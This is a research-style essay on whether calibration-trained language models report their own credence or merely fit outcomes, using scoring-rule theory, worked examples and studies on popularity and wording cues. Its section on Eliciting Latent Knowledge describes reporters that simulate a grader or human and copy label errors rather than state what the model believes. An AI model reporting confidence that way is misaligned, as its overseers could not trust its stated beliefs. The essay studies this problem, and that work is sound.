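The calibration part of the Brier score is the average squared gap between a report and the success rate of the answers given that report. The refinement part is the average variance of outcomes among answers with the same report, so it is low when the reports separate right answers from wrong ones. In one of Foster and Hart's examples, it rains on every odd day and never on an even day. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days is miscalibrated but separates rainy days from dry ones perfectly, and scores 0.0625. Foster and Hart conclude that the Brier score is a better test of expertise than calibration alone.

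### Questions on which the credence is wrong

In this example the credence rule also gets the best Brier score, but that depends on the credences being accurate. Suppose the example also included 20 questions about popular misconceptions, which the model can recognize from their wording. The model has a credence of 0.9 in each of its answers, but only 30% of them are right. Reporting 30% on these questions gives an average Brier score of 0.21, while reporting 90% gives a worse score of 0.57. The difference, 0.36, is the squared distance between the two reports, as the derivation of the best report under a Brier reward implies.

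The next table compares four rules on all 120 questions.

| Rule | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | 90% or 40% | 0.10 | 0.233 |
| Corrected credence | 73% or 40% | 0 | 0.215 |
| Subject and misconception | 80%, 50% or 30% | 0 | 0.206 |
| Credence, with an exception for misconceptions | 90%, 40% or 30% | 0 | 0.173 |

Under the corrected credence rule, the model reports the actual success rate at each level of credence. Of the 70 answers with credence 0.9, 51 are right, so it reports 73% for each of them. This restores calibration but gives the misconceptions the same reported confidence as other answers with high credence. The rule that ignores credence does better than both rules that use only credence.

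Under the best rule, the report is based on the model's credence for the original 100 questions but not for the other 20. The report for a misconception is 30%, which is lower than the report for an answer with credence 0.4, so the reports no longer rank the answers in the same order as the model's credences.

Training could reach the same score by changing the credence instead, so that it fell to 0.3 on misconceptions and the report followed it.

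### Conditions for the best report to equal the credence

Let *Z* stand for all the information that the reporting computation can use. The best report given that information is the success rate among answers that look the same to it, and this equals the credence if two further equalities hold:

$$r^* = \Pr(\text{correct} \mid Z) = \Pr(\text{correct} \mid c) = c$$

For a trained model to state its credence on new questions, five conditions are then enough:

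1. The credence is itself calibrated.
2. No other usable information predicts correctness once the credence is known.
3. The reporting computation can read the credence.
4. Training reaches the optimum.
5. Deployment resembles training.

Of these conditions, calibration of the credence is the least necessary. Suppose the model is overconfident, with a credence of 0.99 where 90% of its answers are right and 0.7 where 40% are right. The best reports are still 90% and 40%. These reports are a monotone transformation of the credence, meaning that a higher credence always gets a higher report. They therefore still track the model's belief and have the same AUROC as the credence, but they no longer equal it. A user can read 40% as the share of such answers that are right, but would have to know the transformation and undo it to learn how strongly the model favours the answer.

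Foster and Hart call this kind of correction relabelling. If it rained on 40% of the days when the forecast was 70%, we can replace every 70% with 40% without changing how the days are grouped. They prove that, for any sequence of weather, a forecaster can make nearly the same gain without hindsight by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. Training on correctness labels could do something similar, with the model's credence as the original forecast.

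Relabelling forecasts with their observed frequencies does not always preserve their order. In their survey *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock's findings about political and economic pundits. Optimists gave 65% to good outcomes that happened 15% of the time, and pessimists gave 70% to bad outcomes that happened 12% of the time. Correcting the forecasts to match these frequencies turns 65% into 15% and 70% into 12%, so the higher forecast becomes the lower one. A model whose errors differ by subject would need a different correction for each subject, so its corrected report would depend on the subject as well as the credence.

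This is where other information comes in. We can calculate how much a cue *z* improves the Brier score of a report that already makes the best use of the credence:

$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}\left[\bigl(\Pr(\text{correct} \mid c, z) - \Pr(\text{correct} \mid c)\bigr)^2\right]$$

A cue is worth something only if it shifts the success rate among answers with the same credence. In the original example, the subject's fame is worth nothing once the credence is known, because answers with credence 0.9 are right 90% of the time whether or not the subject is famous. Recognizing misconceptions is worth 0.043 per question, the difference between 0.215 and 0.173 in the table above (before rounding). It would be surprising if no cue were worth anything in a real model, because the computation that produces the answer would need to use everything in the text that bears on whether the answer is right.

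How much access the reporting computation has to the credence depends on how the network works, and access may be partial. Suppose the computation receives a noisy signal that the credence is "high" or "low", and the signal is correct 80% of the time. With this signal alone, the best reports are 80% and 50%, which give a Brier score of 0.205, no better than the subject rule. With both the signal and the subject, the best reports are as follows.

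| | Reading "high" | Reading "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Famous subject | 87% | 65% |
| Obscure subject | 65% | 43% |

The Brier score improves to 0.194. Even when the subject adds no predictive information beyond the true credence, it can improve a report based on an imperfect reading of that credence. The report then depends on both the credence and the subject for every question, so whether it is tracking belief or matching outcomes is a matter of degree.

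Training may also stop before the model reaches the best report. If the model in the original example starts by stating 95% for every answer, its Brier score is 0.3175 and its ECE is 0.30. Switching to a constant 65% improves the Brier score by 0.09 and brings the ECE to zero. Distinguishing famous subjects from obscure ones improves the score by another 0.0225, and using its credence improves it by a further 0.04. More than half of the possible improvement therefore requires no information about any particular question. A developer who tracked only the ECE would think training was complete before the model had learned to distinguish its more reliable answers from its less reliable ones.

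The last condition concerns new questions. Suppose users ask the trained model about minor details in the lives of famous people, and its credence is 0.9 for 10 answers and 0.4 for the other 40. Half the answers are right. The subject rule still gives 80%, which is now 30 points too high, while the credence rule stays calibrated.

A model that reports its credence could also be poorly calibrated. If it has a credence of 0.9 in all of these answers but half are wrong, its stated confidence will be 40 points too high, while a model that has learned to state 50% for unusual questions will appear well calibrated. Calibration on new questions, good or poor, therefore does not show whether a model is reporting its credence.

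ConfTuner's results can be read either way. Li and colleagues trained a Llama model on HotpotQA and tested it on four other datasets. Its ECE was 0.04 on both HotpotQA and TriviaQA, but 0.13 on school mathematics, 0.14 on questions that require implicit reasoning steps, and 0.20 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that commonly mislead people. Before training, the ECE on TruthfulQA was 0.38. The remaining error on TruthfulQA might come from a reporting rule based on cues that don't predict correctness on misleading questions, or equally from an accurate report of a credence that is too high on those questions.

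Together, the five conditions guarantee only that the report equals the credence. A separate computation could still produce that number from the text, but it would have to match the credence on every question, which is much harder than learning two success rates.

### Eliciting a belief and fitting outcomes

Proper scoring rules have a reputation for making forecasters honest, which can make the conditions above look unnecessary. The reputation comes from an argument about a forecaster who has a belief and wants a high score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, trace the idea back to at least 1952 and give a rigorous version of the statistician Leonard Savage's representation.

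For a yes-or-no event, take the Brier score as a reward, −(*r*−*a*)². A forecaster with credence *p* who reports *p* expects to receive

$$G(p) = -p(1-p)$$

Plotted against *p*, this is a convex curve, shaped like a bowl. If she reports some other number *r*, her expected reward is the height at *p* of the straight line that touches the bowl at *r*. That line lies below the bowl everywhere except at *r*, so she expects less than if she had reported *p*. Under some technical conditions, every proper scoring rule comes from a convex curve in this way, a result known as Savage's representation.

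The forecaster calculates all these expectations with her own credence, so she expects to do best by reporting it even if it is badly wrong. The argument also assumes that she cares only about her average score. A forecaster who dislikes risk may prefer a report nearer the middle, which limits her losses.

Gradient training scores reports against the recorded outcomes and adjusts the network towards reports that scored well, without using the model's credence in the calculation. On the questions about misconceptions, the model's credence is 0.9 but its actual success rate is 0.3. The table gives the average Brier penalty for each report, calculated first from the credence and then from the success rate.

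| Report | Penalty expected from the credence | Actual average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| 30% | 0.45 | 0.21 |

An agent that held this credence and maximized its own expected score would report 90%. Training on outcomes favours 30%. The scoring rule is the same in both columns, and only the probabilities used to take the average differ:

$$\text{elicitation: } \max_r\ \mathbb{E}_{a \sim c}\,[S(r,a)] \qquad \text{training: } \max_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(r_\theta(x_i), a_i)$$

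Here *S* is the reward for a report, *a* ~ *c* means the answer is right with probability *c*, and θ stands for the network's weights.

Gneiting and Raftery distinguish two uses of scoring rules, elicitation and estimation. In elicitation, a score encourages a person to report honestly. In estimation, a statistician chooses the model parameters that get the highest average score on a sample. If the true parameters are among the options, the chosen ones approach them as the sample grows. Training a network's confidence on correctness labels is estimation, which involves no belief to reveal or conceal.

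Papers on language models sometimes describe the result in the language of belief elicitation. Li and colleagues prove a theorem about the probability that an answer is right given the question, but they write that their loss encourages the model to "report its true probability of being correct". Like the proofs for the other rewards, their theorem implies nothing about the model's beliefs without further premises about its credence.

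Training might produce a model that represents the scoring rule and chooses reports that it expects to score well. Savage's argument would apply to such a model, which would report its credence for the same reason a human forecaster would. But nothing in the reward requires training to produce this motive. On the misconceptions, the model would score 0.36 worse per question than one that reported 30%, so further training would push against either its motive or its credence.

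### Calibration without any knowledge

The statistician Philip Dawid, quoted in Foster and Vohra's survey, defined calibration for weather forecasters much as researchers now define it for language models. His test compares only forecasts and outcomes, and a forecaster can pass it without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Vohra's *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) showed that a forecaster who chooses forecasts partly at random can be sure of becoming calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. The randomness is essential because an adversary facing a forecaster with a fixed method could make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, and every forecast would be badly off.

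Their survey sketches a proof that treats forecasting as a game against Nature. The forecaster may use only the values 0, 1/*k*, 2/*k*, …, 1, and its loss grows with its calibration error. Suppose Nature first announces how it will randomize the weather. The forecaster can then calculate the chance of rain each day and round it to the nearest permitted value, which keeps the expected calibration error small. So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy Nature could announce. By the minimax theorem, which says that in such a game it makes no difference who commits first, the forecaster must also have one randomized strategy that does well against all of them.

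Stricter checks don't remove the problem, even if we require calibration separately on odd and even days, or on days that follow rain. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* (Lehrer, 2001) shows that a forecaster who knows the list of tests can pass all of them at once, even if the list includes every test a computer could carry out. A theorem by Alvaro Sandroni, which Foster and Vohra also describe, extends the result beyond calibration. If a test gives a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities would almost always pass it, then an ignorant forecaster can pass it with the same high probability.

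These results do not describe how a trained language model produces its confidence. The ignorant forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast, whereas a deployed model with fixed weights usually gets no such feedback. Passing a test without knowledge can also take a lot of computation. Lance Fortnow and Vohra constructed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers. The theorems do show, however, that a record of calibrated forecasts is not enough to establish that the forecaster knew anything about the events.

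Foster and Vohra point out that a proper score lets us compare two forecasters but not validate one alone, because nobody knows in advance how low a weather forecaster's score could be. In our example, someone who saw only the subject rule's Brier score of 0.205 could not tell that 0.165 was achievable.

Comparing forecasters with each other is more informative. A test by Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart, which the survey describes, checks whether each forecaster is calibrated conditional on what the others predicted. On the original 100 questions, the subject rule fails this test. When it gives 80%, its answers are right 90% of the time if the credence rule gives 90%, but only 40% of the time if the credence rule gives 40%. The credence rule passes because its success rate at a given credence is the same whatever the subject rule reports. On the extended set of 120 questions, the credence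 rule also fails if another forecaster recognizes misconceptions. The test therefore shows whether a report left out information that another forecaster used, but not where the report's own information came from.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

The difficulty also arises for reports about things other than confidence. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a general form of it using an imaginary vault that guards a diamond. One part of a network, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. A second part, the reporter, has access to the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to judge confidently.

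"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" contrasts two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator looks up what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would conclude. Both give the right answer on the training cases, so they have the same loss. They disagree when a thief tampers with the camera and the video shows a diamond that is no longer there.

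Belief-tracking corresponds to the direct translator and output matching to the human simulator, except that the model now simulates the grader instead of a human. Confidence training has one advantage over the vault example, because the subject rule scores worse than the credence rule on the training questions themselves, so the reward differs between them. The true counterpart of the human simulator is a rule that predicts success from the question and answer as finely as the credence does. The separate classifiers that Damani and colleagues trained came fairly close to such a rule on familiar questions.

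Errors in the labels further favour a model that predicts the label over one that reports its own belief. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the people who label the data ever make a mistake, training favours the human simulator, which copies the mistake. Automatic graders also make mistakes. Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA answers by exact string match, which can reject a correct answer in a different wording. Suppose a model has a well-founded credence of 0.9 that it has named the right city, but the grader rejects a third of the correct names because they include the country. The grader then accepts 60% of the answers. The average squared error is 0.24 if the model reports 60% and 0.33 if it reports 90%, so the reward favours a forecast of the grader's verdict over the model's credence in the city.

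### Whether reading the credence is easier to learn

A reward that permits several reporting rules does not determine which one training will find. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible at first sight that training would naturally produce the direct translator, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening and only has to put it into words. They then propose ways to guarantee this result and look for cases where each one fails.

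One idea is to penalize complexity, since the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator only has to map internal states to human concepts. But that mapping gets more complex as the predictor's concepts get further from ours. If the predictor represents a room as particles, the translator has to find the people among them, and simulating a human may be simpler.

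Another option is to penalize computing time, because the translator can reuse results the predictor has already computed. They consider this more promising, but the advantage disappears if the training questions are so easy that simulating a person takes little computation. They leave open whether a well-chosen dataset could reliably make translation take less computation than simulating a person.

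*ELK prize results* describes a third proposal, which is to reward reporters whose answers are sensitive to changes in the predictor's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a human would consider possible. Its answers change whenever the state changes, but they don't convey what the state represents. Similarly, a confidence report could depend on a network's activations without depending on its credence.

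These are worst-case counterexamples, and typical training may have better results. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Article review: Discovering Latent Knowledge, Burns, Ye et al.*, one participant objects to the assumption that training always selects whatever policy would exploit the reward most fully. The participant argues that rewards strengthen the computations that were active when the reward arrived, so imperfect labels do not rule out an honest reporter. On this view, the result depends heavily on what the network already computes when training begins. A model that has just chosen an answer has computed something about how strongly it favours that answer, and a small adjustment might be enough to make the model report it.

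The worked example gives some support to this reply. A model that has learned the subject rule can improve its Brier score by 0.04 by reading the credence, but a model that already reads the credence gains nothing from adding the subject. Long enough training would therefore replace the subject rule with reading the credence, and the score would give no incentive to switch back. Reading the credence is also one rule for all subjects, whereas a table of success rates needs an entry for each.

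But the argument assumes that the credence is accurate and easy to read. When the reading is blurred, the subject is still informative, and the best report uses both the reading and the subject. The comparison of complexity also differs from the one in the vault example, because a human simulator is complex, while the subject rule consists of two numbers and a judgement about whether a name is famous. A language model may well have made that judgement before it starts its answer. Training could pick up such a rule early and stop before finding a better one.

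The choice of training questions affects this balance. Suppose the developers picked 50 famous and 50 obscure questions so that the credence was 0.9 on half of each. The success rate would be 65% for both groups, and the subject rule would score 0.2275, the same as the constant rule, so a network could no longer improve on the constant rule by learning who is famous. The credence rule would still score 0.165.

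## Entity popularity and surface cues as shortcuts for confidence

Few real question sets balance fame against difficulty in this way. Language models learn facts from text, which repeats facts about well-known people and works far more often than facts about obscure ones. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, measured the effect with questions about who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page about it, and also counted co-occurrences, meaning Wikipedia articles that mention both the question's subject and its answer.

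On film questions, Qwen2-7B was right more often when the film was popular and when the film and its director often appeared together. The partial correlations, which control for the other popularity measures, were 0.29 and 0.32, respectively. The director's fame made almost no difference (−0.04).

A model can therefore earn a good part of a confidence reward by basing its confidence on how famous the subject is. In the earlier example with famous and obscure subjects, a model that began by always stating 95% could get about three quarters of the possible improvement in its Brier score this way.

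As in that example, the rule fails on minor details about famous people. A model's training data may contain Michael Jordan's name many times without ever naming his first landlord. A fame rule would also put too little confidence in some correct answers about obscure people. Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese amateur astronomer, was among the least-viewed subjects in an experiment in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), but Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly stated in two separate responses that he helped discover Comet Ikeya-Seki in 1965.

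### What popularity adds to token probability

Ni and colleagues compared popularity with the probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer, testing how well each sorts answers into right and wrong. The table shows the share of answers each signal sorted correctly, averaged over the models and the three question sets.

| Signal | Sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Popularity of the question's subject | 64.5% |
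| Popularity of the answer | 64.1% |
| Co-occurrence of subject and answer | 79.0% |
| Token probability | 77.1% |
| Token probability and all three popularity signals | 83.7% |

Fame alone was a modest cue. Co-occurrence did slightly better than token probability overall, but only because of its results on films and songs. On players' birthplaces, co-occurrence sorted 62.0% of answers correctly, compared with 68.7% for token probability.

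The researchers also trained small networks on correctness labels to turn these signals into a confidence. A network given only token probability had a Brier score of 0.103 and an AUROC of 0.835. Adding the co-occurrence count improved these to 0.081 and 0.876, but slightly worsened the ECE, from 0.031 to 0.041. By the earlier formula for the value of a cue, co-occurrence was worth roughly 0.022 per question to a report that already used token probability well. If token probability stands in for the credence, a reward for correctness would favour using co-occurrence as well.

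A language model can't look up Wikipedia counts while it answers, so it has to rely on a noisier estimate of popularity. When Ni and colleagues had the models estimate the popularity signals, adding all three estimates to token probability raised the share of correctly sorted answers only from 77.1% to 79.0%. The cue also helped less on unfamiliar kinds of question. When networks were trained on one set of questions and tested on another, adding co-occurrence raised AUROC only from 0.828 to 0.845, and calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.137 to 0.147.

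### Popularity in the credence itself

Token probability is higher for popular associations. Ni and colleagues looked only at wrong answers, where differences in correctness can't explain differences in confidence. For GPT-3.5, the partial correlation between co-occurrence and token probability was 0.50 on films and 0.66 on songs. For the other five models, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.27 on films and from 0.14 to 0.46 on songs. Among the three Qwen2.5 models, the correlation was no weaker in the larger ones. On birthplaces, it was close to zero, perhaps because players and cities rarely appear in the same article.

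Ni and colleagues suggest that a model that can't recall the right answer tends to give a familiar one instead. Their figures for GPT-3.5 support this for birthplaces, where the median wrong city had 186 Wikipedia pages and the median right city had 75. The tendency is not general, though, since the median wrong film director had only 5 pages, compared with 21 for the right one.

The researchers tested released models without giving them calibration training, and they measured confidence with a proxy for the models' credence rather than a number the models stated. If familiar associations inflate a model's credence, a faithful report of it will be inflated too, so stated confidence could correlate with an entity's popularity even if the model is reporting its beliefs.

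Most of the much larger apparent effect in one multiple-choice experiment comes from its design. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers for each of 12,210 questions. They scored each option's popularity by Wikipedia page views, setting the most viewed option in each question to 1. They tested 22 released models, again without calibration training, and used the probability of the chosen option as the confidence. As the chosen option grew more popular, confidence stayed between about 0.54 and 0.59 while accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.03.

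Their more detailed figures come from one of the four question sources, using questions where all three wrong options are more popular than the right one.

| Popularity of the chosen option | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Above 0.7 | 0.52 | 0.04 |

In this condition the most popular option is always wrong, and the correct option can score above 0.7 only if all four options are about equally popular. A model that chose at random would show the same collapse in the bottom row.

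Overall accuracy is a better test of whether popular wrong options mislead models, and it hardly changed. It averaged 42.5% with randomly chosen wrong options, 43.8% when the wrong options were all more popular than the right one, and 43.3% when they were all less popular. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous wrong options are sometimes easier to rule out. They also point out that 29% of the errors with popular wrong options were on questions that the same model got right with unpopular ones. But average accuracy was nearly the same in both conditions, so models must have got about as many questions right with popular wrong options but wrong with unpopular ones.

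Confidence did not rise with the popularity of the chosen option either. On the largest source of questions, the correlation between the two was between −0.12 and 0.05 for all 22 models when the wrong options were random, and negative for 21 of them when the wrong options were popular.

The experiment does show that the models' probabilities depended little on a cue that predicted errors almost perfectly in the artificial condition. Calibration training on such questions would teach a model to lower its confidence in famous options, the reverse of the usual fame rule.

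### Popularity in stated confidence

Jeripity Venkata asked eight models, used as released, to state their confidence while answering 200 factual questions. Half the questions were about the most-viewed entities in a standard question set and half were about the least-viewed. The models saw a document that gave a wrong answer, reasoned step by step, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and then gave their own answer.

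The correlation between confidence and page views was 0.305 across all the questions but −0.005 within the obscure half. The overall correlation came from the difference between the halves, with confidence ratings of about 5 for famous subjects and 3 for obscure ones. In the obscure half, ratings did correlate with whether the model had answered the question correctly before it saw the document, but only at 0.134, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in the ratings.

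The pattern resembles the subject rule with a slight influence from knowledge of the particular fact. However, page views vary little within the obscure half, and that alone could hide a link with fame. The pooled link may also reflect knowledge, since models know more about famous subjects. A single right or wrong answer is a coarse measure of credence, so 0.134 probably understates how much the ratings depended on credence. The models also gave their ratings after reading a document that contradicted the right answer, so some ratings may express confidence in the document.

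GPT-4o's ratings correlated more strongly with fame (0.31) than with earlier correctness (0.21), while Claude Sonnet 4.6's correlated about equally with both (0.38 and 0.39). The comparison is only suggestive because page views are continuous and correctness is yes-or-no, which affects how large each correlation can get.

### Wording in the reasoning

Cues can also come from the model's own text. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, collected the reasoning of seven released models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They appended "So, the answer is" to the reasoning and took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. They then fitted two regressions on the word sequences in the reasoning, one to predict this confidence and the other to predict whether the answer was right. Here too, the researchers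 did no calibration training.

In one of the models, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the sequence "options hmm let" was associated with higher confidence and "really stuck" with lower confidence. The sequences most strongly linked to confidence all had a weight of zero for accuracy. Exact zeros usually mean that the fitting method discarded weak predictors, so small links with accuracy may remain. The words may also result from the model's credence instead of causing it. For example, "really stuck" may appear in the reasoning because no option has a high probability yet.

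To test for a causal effect, Ozaki and colleagues told the models to avoid the five sequences most strongly linked to high confidence. ECE fell in six of the seven models and stayed the same in the other. But accuracy also changed, rising from 27% to 50% in Qwen2.5 and falling from 80% to 73% in Phi-4. Telling the models to use the same sequences, which should have made calibration worse, also lowered ECE in five of the seven. The instructions evidently affected more than the use of those sequences. In a cleaner test, the researchers left the prompt alone and slightly lowered the scores of the relevant tokens during generation. This reduced ECE in several models while accuracy mostly changed little, so wording probably has some effect on calibration by itself.

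A model trained with RLCR writes its confidence after its reasoning, so it could base that confidence directly on expressions of doubt in the reasoning. Damani and colleagues' largest classifier apparently used similar signs of doubt in another model's solutions.

### Separating fame from credence

The experiments so far show which cues a confidence report could use, but not whether a calibration reward teaches models to use them. A literature search found no study that measures how much a model's confidence depends on popularity both before and after calibration training. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* compares a model before and after such training and reports that most of its errors moved from high to low confidence. However, a model that had only learned to report low confidence when it sees an obscure name could show the same shift.

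A before-and-after study would have to separate fame from credence, most simply by comparing questions about equally famous subjects. In the example with 100 questions, the subject rule has an AUROC of 0.66 overall but only 0.50 within each group, because it gives every answer in a group the same number. The credence rule still has an AUROC of 0.75 on famous subjects and 0.66 on obscure ones. But matching, like Jeripity Venkata's obscure half, leaves so little variation in fame that a real effect of fame could go unnoticed.

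Partial correlation avoids this by keeping all the questions and removing the influence of credence statistically. With *r* for the stated confidence, *f* for fame and *c* for the credence, the correlation between confidence and fame that remains is

$$\rho_{rf\cdot c} = \frac{\rho_{rf} - \rho_{rc}\,\rho_{fc}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{rc}^2)(1-\rho_{fc}^2)}}$$

Suppose fame has a correlation of 0.6 with the credence, and a report that depends on fame only through the credence has a correlation of 0.8 with the credence. The report then has a correlation of 0.48 with fame, and the partial correlation between the report and fame, controlling for the credence, is zero, as it should be.

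In practice, researchers have only a proxy for the credence. If the proxy's correlation with the true credence is 0.8, the partial correlation for the same report is 0.26, so the report would appear to use fame directly even though it doesn't. A single partial correlation is therefore hard to interpret, but a clear rise after training would be informative if the proxy remained as good as before.

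Questions on which fame and credence disagree give a more direct test.

| | High credence | Low credence |
|---|---|---|
| Famous subject | Both rules report high confidence | Fame rule high, credence rule low |
| Obscure subject | Fame rule low, credence rule high | Both rules report low confidence |

Researchers should choose these questions by an estimate of the model's credence, such as answer concentration, rather than by whether the model is right. Ni and colleagues' results show that a model can assign a high probability to a wrong answer that often appears alongside the subject.

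Researchers can also change what the model knows and keep the question the same. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, taught seven models new facts and asked them before and after whether they could answer each question correctly. Accuracy rose in all seven, but the AUROC of the yes-or-no judgement fell in six. In the worst case, Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.52.

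A judgement based on the wording of the question would fail to follow new knowledge in this way. But training on facts can also disrupt a judgement based on the model's state, so we can't identify the cause from the drop alone.

As a remedy, Fu and colleagues trained the judgement on correctness labels from several versions of the model, saved while it was learning the facts. The same question could then have the label "no" for an early version and "yes" for a later one. A rule based only on the question can't fit both labels, so this training favours a judgement that depends on what the model currently knows. They say that training on a single version generalizes poorly once the model's knowledge changes. Ordinary calibration training falls between these two approaches, since the model changes during training but its developers don't deliberately teach it the answers it lacks.

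### Recognition as an internal state

One objection to this approach is that fame isn't really a surface cue. A question rarely indicates how famous its subject is, so the model has to recognize the name, and recognition is a fact about the model's own state.

There is good evidence for such a state. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many separate features. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones, and the same features worked for players, films, songs and cities. For example, the main unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan".

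These features also affect behaviour. When the researchers steered the smaller chat model with the unknown-entity feature, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Steering with the known-entity feature made refusals slightly rarer and led the model to invent facts about a non-existent player. Steering also slightly shifted the model's answers in the expected direction when it was asked "Are you sure you know" a given entity. The features change how much attention later parts of the network give to the name when they retrieve facts about it, so recognition influences what the model answers as well as whether it answers.

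Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, before its developers trained it to chat and to decline some questions. They suggest that this later training repurposed an existing signal. Confidence training could do the same, and a confidence report that used the signal would then depend on a state that helps determine the answer.

But credence applies to an answer, and a model can recognize the name in a question without knowing the answer. Recognizing Michael Jordan, for example, gives no information about whether the model knows who his first landlord was. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports a similar gap in a family of Polish models. A measure of their activations separated famous athletes from obscure real ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.97. Even the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had a clear familiarity signal, but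 under the strictest grading it got none of 42 familiar entities right, while the model with 11 billion parameters got 19. Training could lower the small model's confidence to match its poor record, but familiarity alone couldn't identify the facts it did know.

Recognizing a specific answer doesn't guarantee recall either. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that models can verify some answers in multiple-choice form that they fail to produce. A model that based its confidence on such recognition would overstate its chance of answering an open question correctly.

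Ferrando and colleagues also found features more closely related to the particular question. They looked for features whose activation just before the answer began differed between questions the chat models answered correctly and questions they answered incorrectly. The best one in the smaller model had an AUROC of 0.73. A confidence report based on such a feature would be closer to tracking the model's belief than one based on recognition of the name.

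According to the psychologist Asher Koriat's cue-utilization account, people infer the strength of a memory from cues rather than measuring it directly. In *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, Koriat (1997) distinguishes intrinsic cues, such as an item's difficulty, extrinsic cues, such as how often the person has studied it, and mnemonic cues, such as how easily it comes to mind. In four experiments with word pairs, difficulty affected people's predictions of their recall about as much as it affected their later recall, but repetition and study time affected the predictions less than they affected recall.

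Those experiments concern predictions people make while learning, not confidence in an answer, but the account extends to judgements made while remembering. Koriat (2008) describes the cues as somewhat valid predictors of memory performance. *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs* uses the term "metacognitive illusion" for the result of relying on invalid cues or overlooking valid ones.

If human confidence is an inference from cues, a model's use of cues doesn't by itself show that its report fails to express a belief. That depends on whether the cue changes with the credence in the particular answer. How easily a person recalls an answer depends on their memory of that fact, but a name is equally famous whether or not they know the fact. A confidence report based on a model's equivalent of ease of recall could count as tracking belief, even if it was sometimes wrong.

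Steering the recognition features won't show which cue the model's stated confidence depends on, because steering also changes how the model retrieves the answer. If stated confidence falls after steering, it could depend directly on recognition, or it could depend on the model's credence in the answer, which steering may have lowered. To distinguish the two, an experimenter would have to alter the recognition signal only after the model has answered, then check whether stated confidence changes while the model's preference for that answer stays the same.

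## Which signal trained confidence follows on unfamiliar questions

Researchers can also test which signal confidence follows by changing the questions instead of the network. Suppose a model has learned only its success rate for each training topic, such as 80% for films and 40% for prizes. It has no rate for eye diseases, so on a question about glaucoma it has to use another topic's rate or an average. A model that reports its credence can do so on any question.

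On unfamiliar questions, trained confidence could follow whether the model is right or how strongly it favours its answer. The two usually rise and fall together, but not when the model strongly favours a false answer. Checking which one confidence follows from question to question is more informative than measuring calibration, which doesn't establish whether the model is reporting its beliefs, as the earlier examples showed.

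### GPT-3 on new kinds of arithmetic

Lin and colleagues ran an early version of this test on GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. They wrote a program that generates 21 kinds of arithmetic question and divided each kind into sub-tasks by the number of digits and how the numbers are written. GPT-3 answered about 10,000 questions, mostly addition and subtraction, and the researchers fine-tuned it to state a confidence after each answer. They then tested it on one set of multiplication, division and related problems such as remainders, and on another set of questions with many right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208".

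The label for each training answer was GPT-3's success rate on the whole sub-task. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this label can be too low for an easy case like 10 × 10 = 100, because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong. Such labels reward a model for reporting the success rate for the category. If GPT-3 gets one of two questions right in a sub-task with a 50% success rate, a model that wrote 100% for the right answer and 0% for the wrong one would have a perfect Brier score, but training would push both numbers towards 50%. This happened in practice. After about 2,700 examples, the fit to the labels kept improving while the Brier score on individual answers levelled off or got worse, so the researchers stopped training there.

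The table compares the stated confidence number with other sources of confidence. The calibration error is computed like the ECE, except that each bin holds the same number of answers.

| Source of confidence | Brier score, many right answers | Calibration error, many right answers | Brier score, multiplication and division | Calibration error, multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number, after fine-tuning | 0.220 | 0.164 | 0.155 | 0.190 |
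| Token probability of the answer, no fine-tuning | 0.374 | 0.337 | 0.104 | 0.094 |
| Probability of "True" after the answer, fine-tuned on correctness labels | 0.337 | 0.384 | 0.117 | 0.071 |
| Best constant from the training questions | 0.341 | 0.311 | 0.153 | 0.085 |

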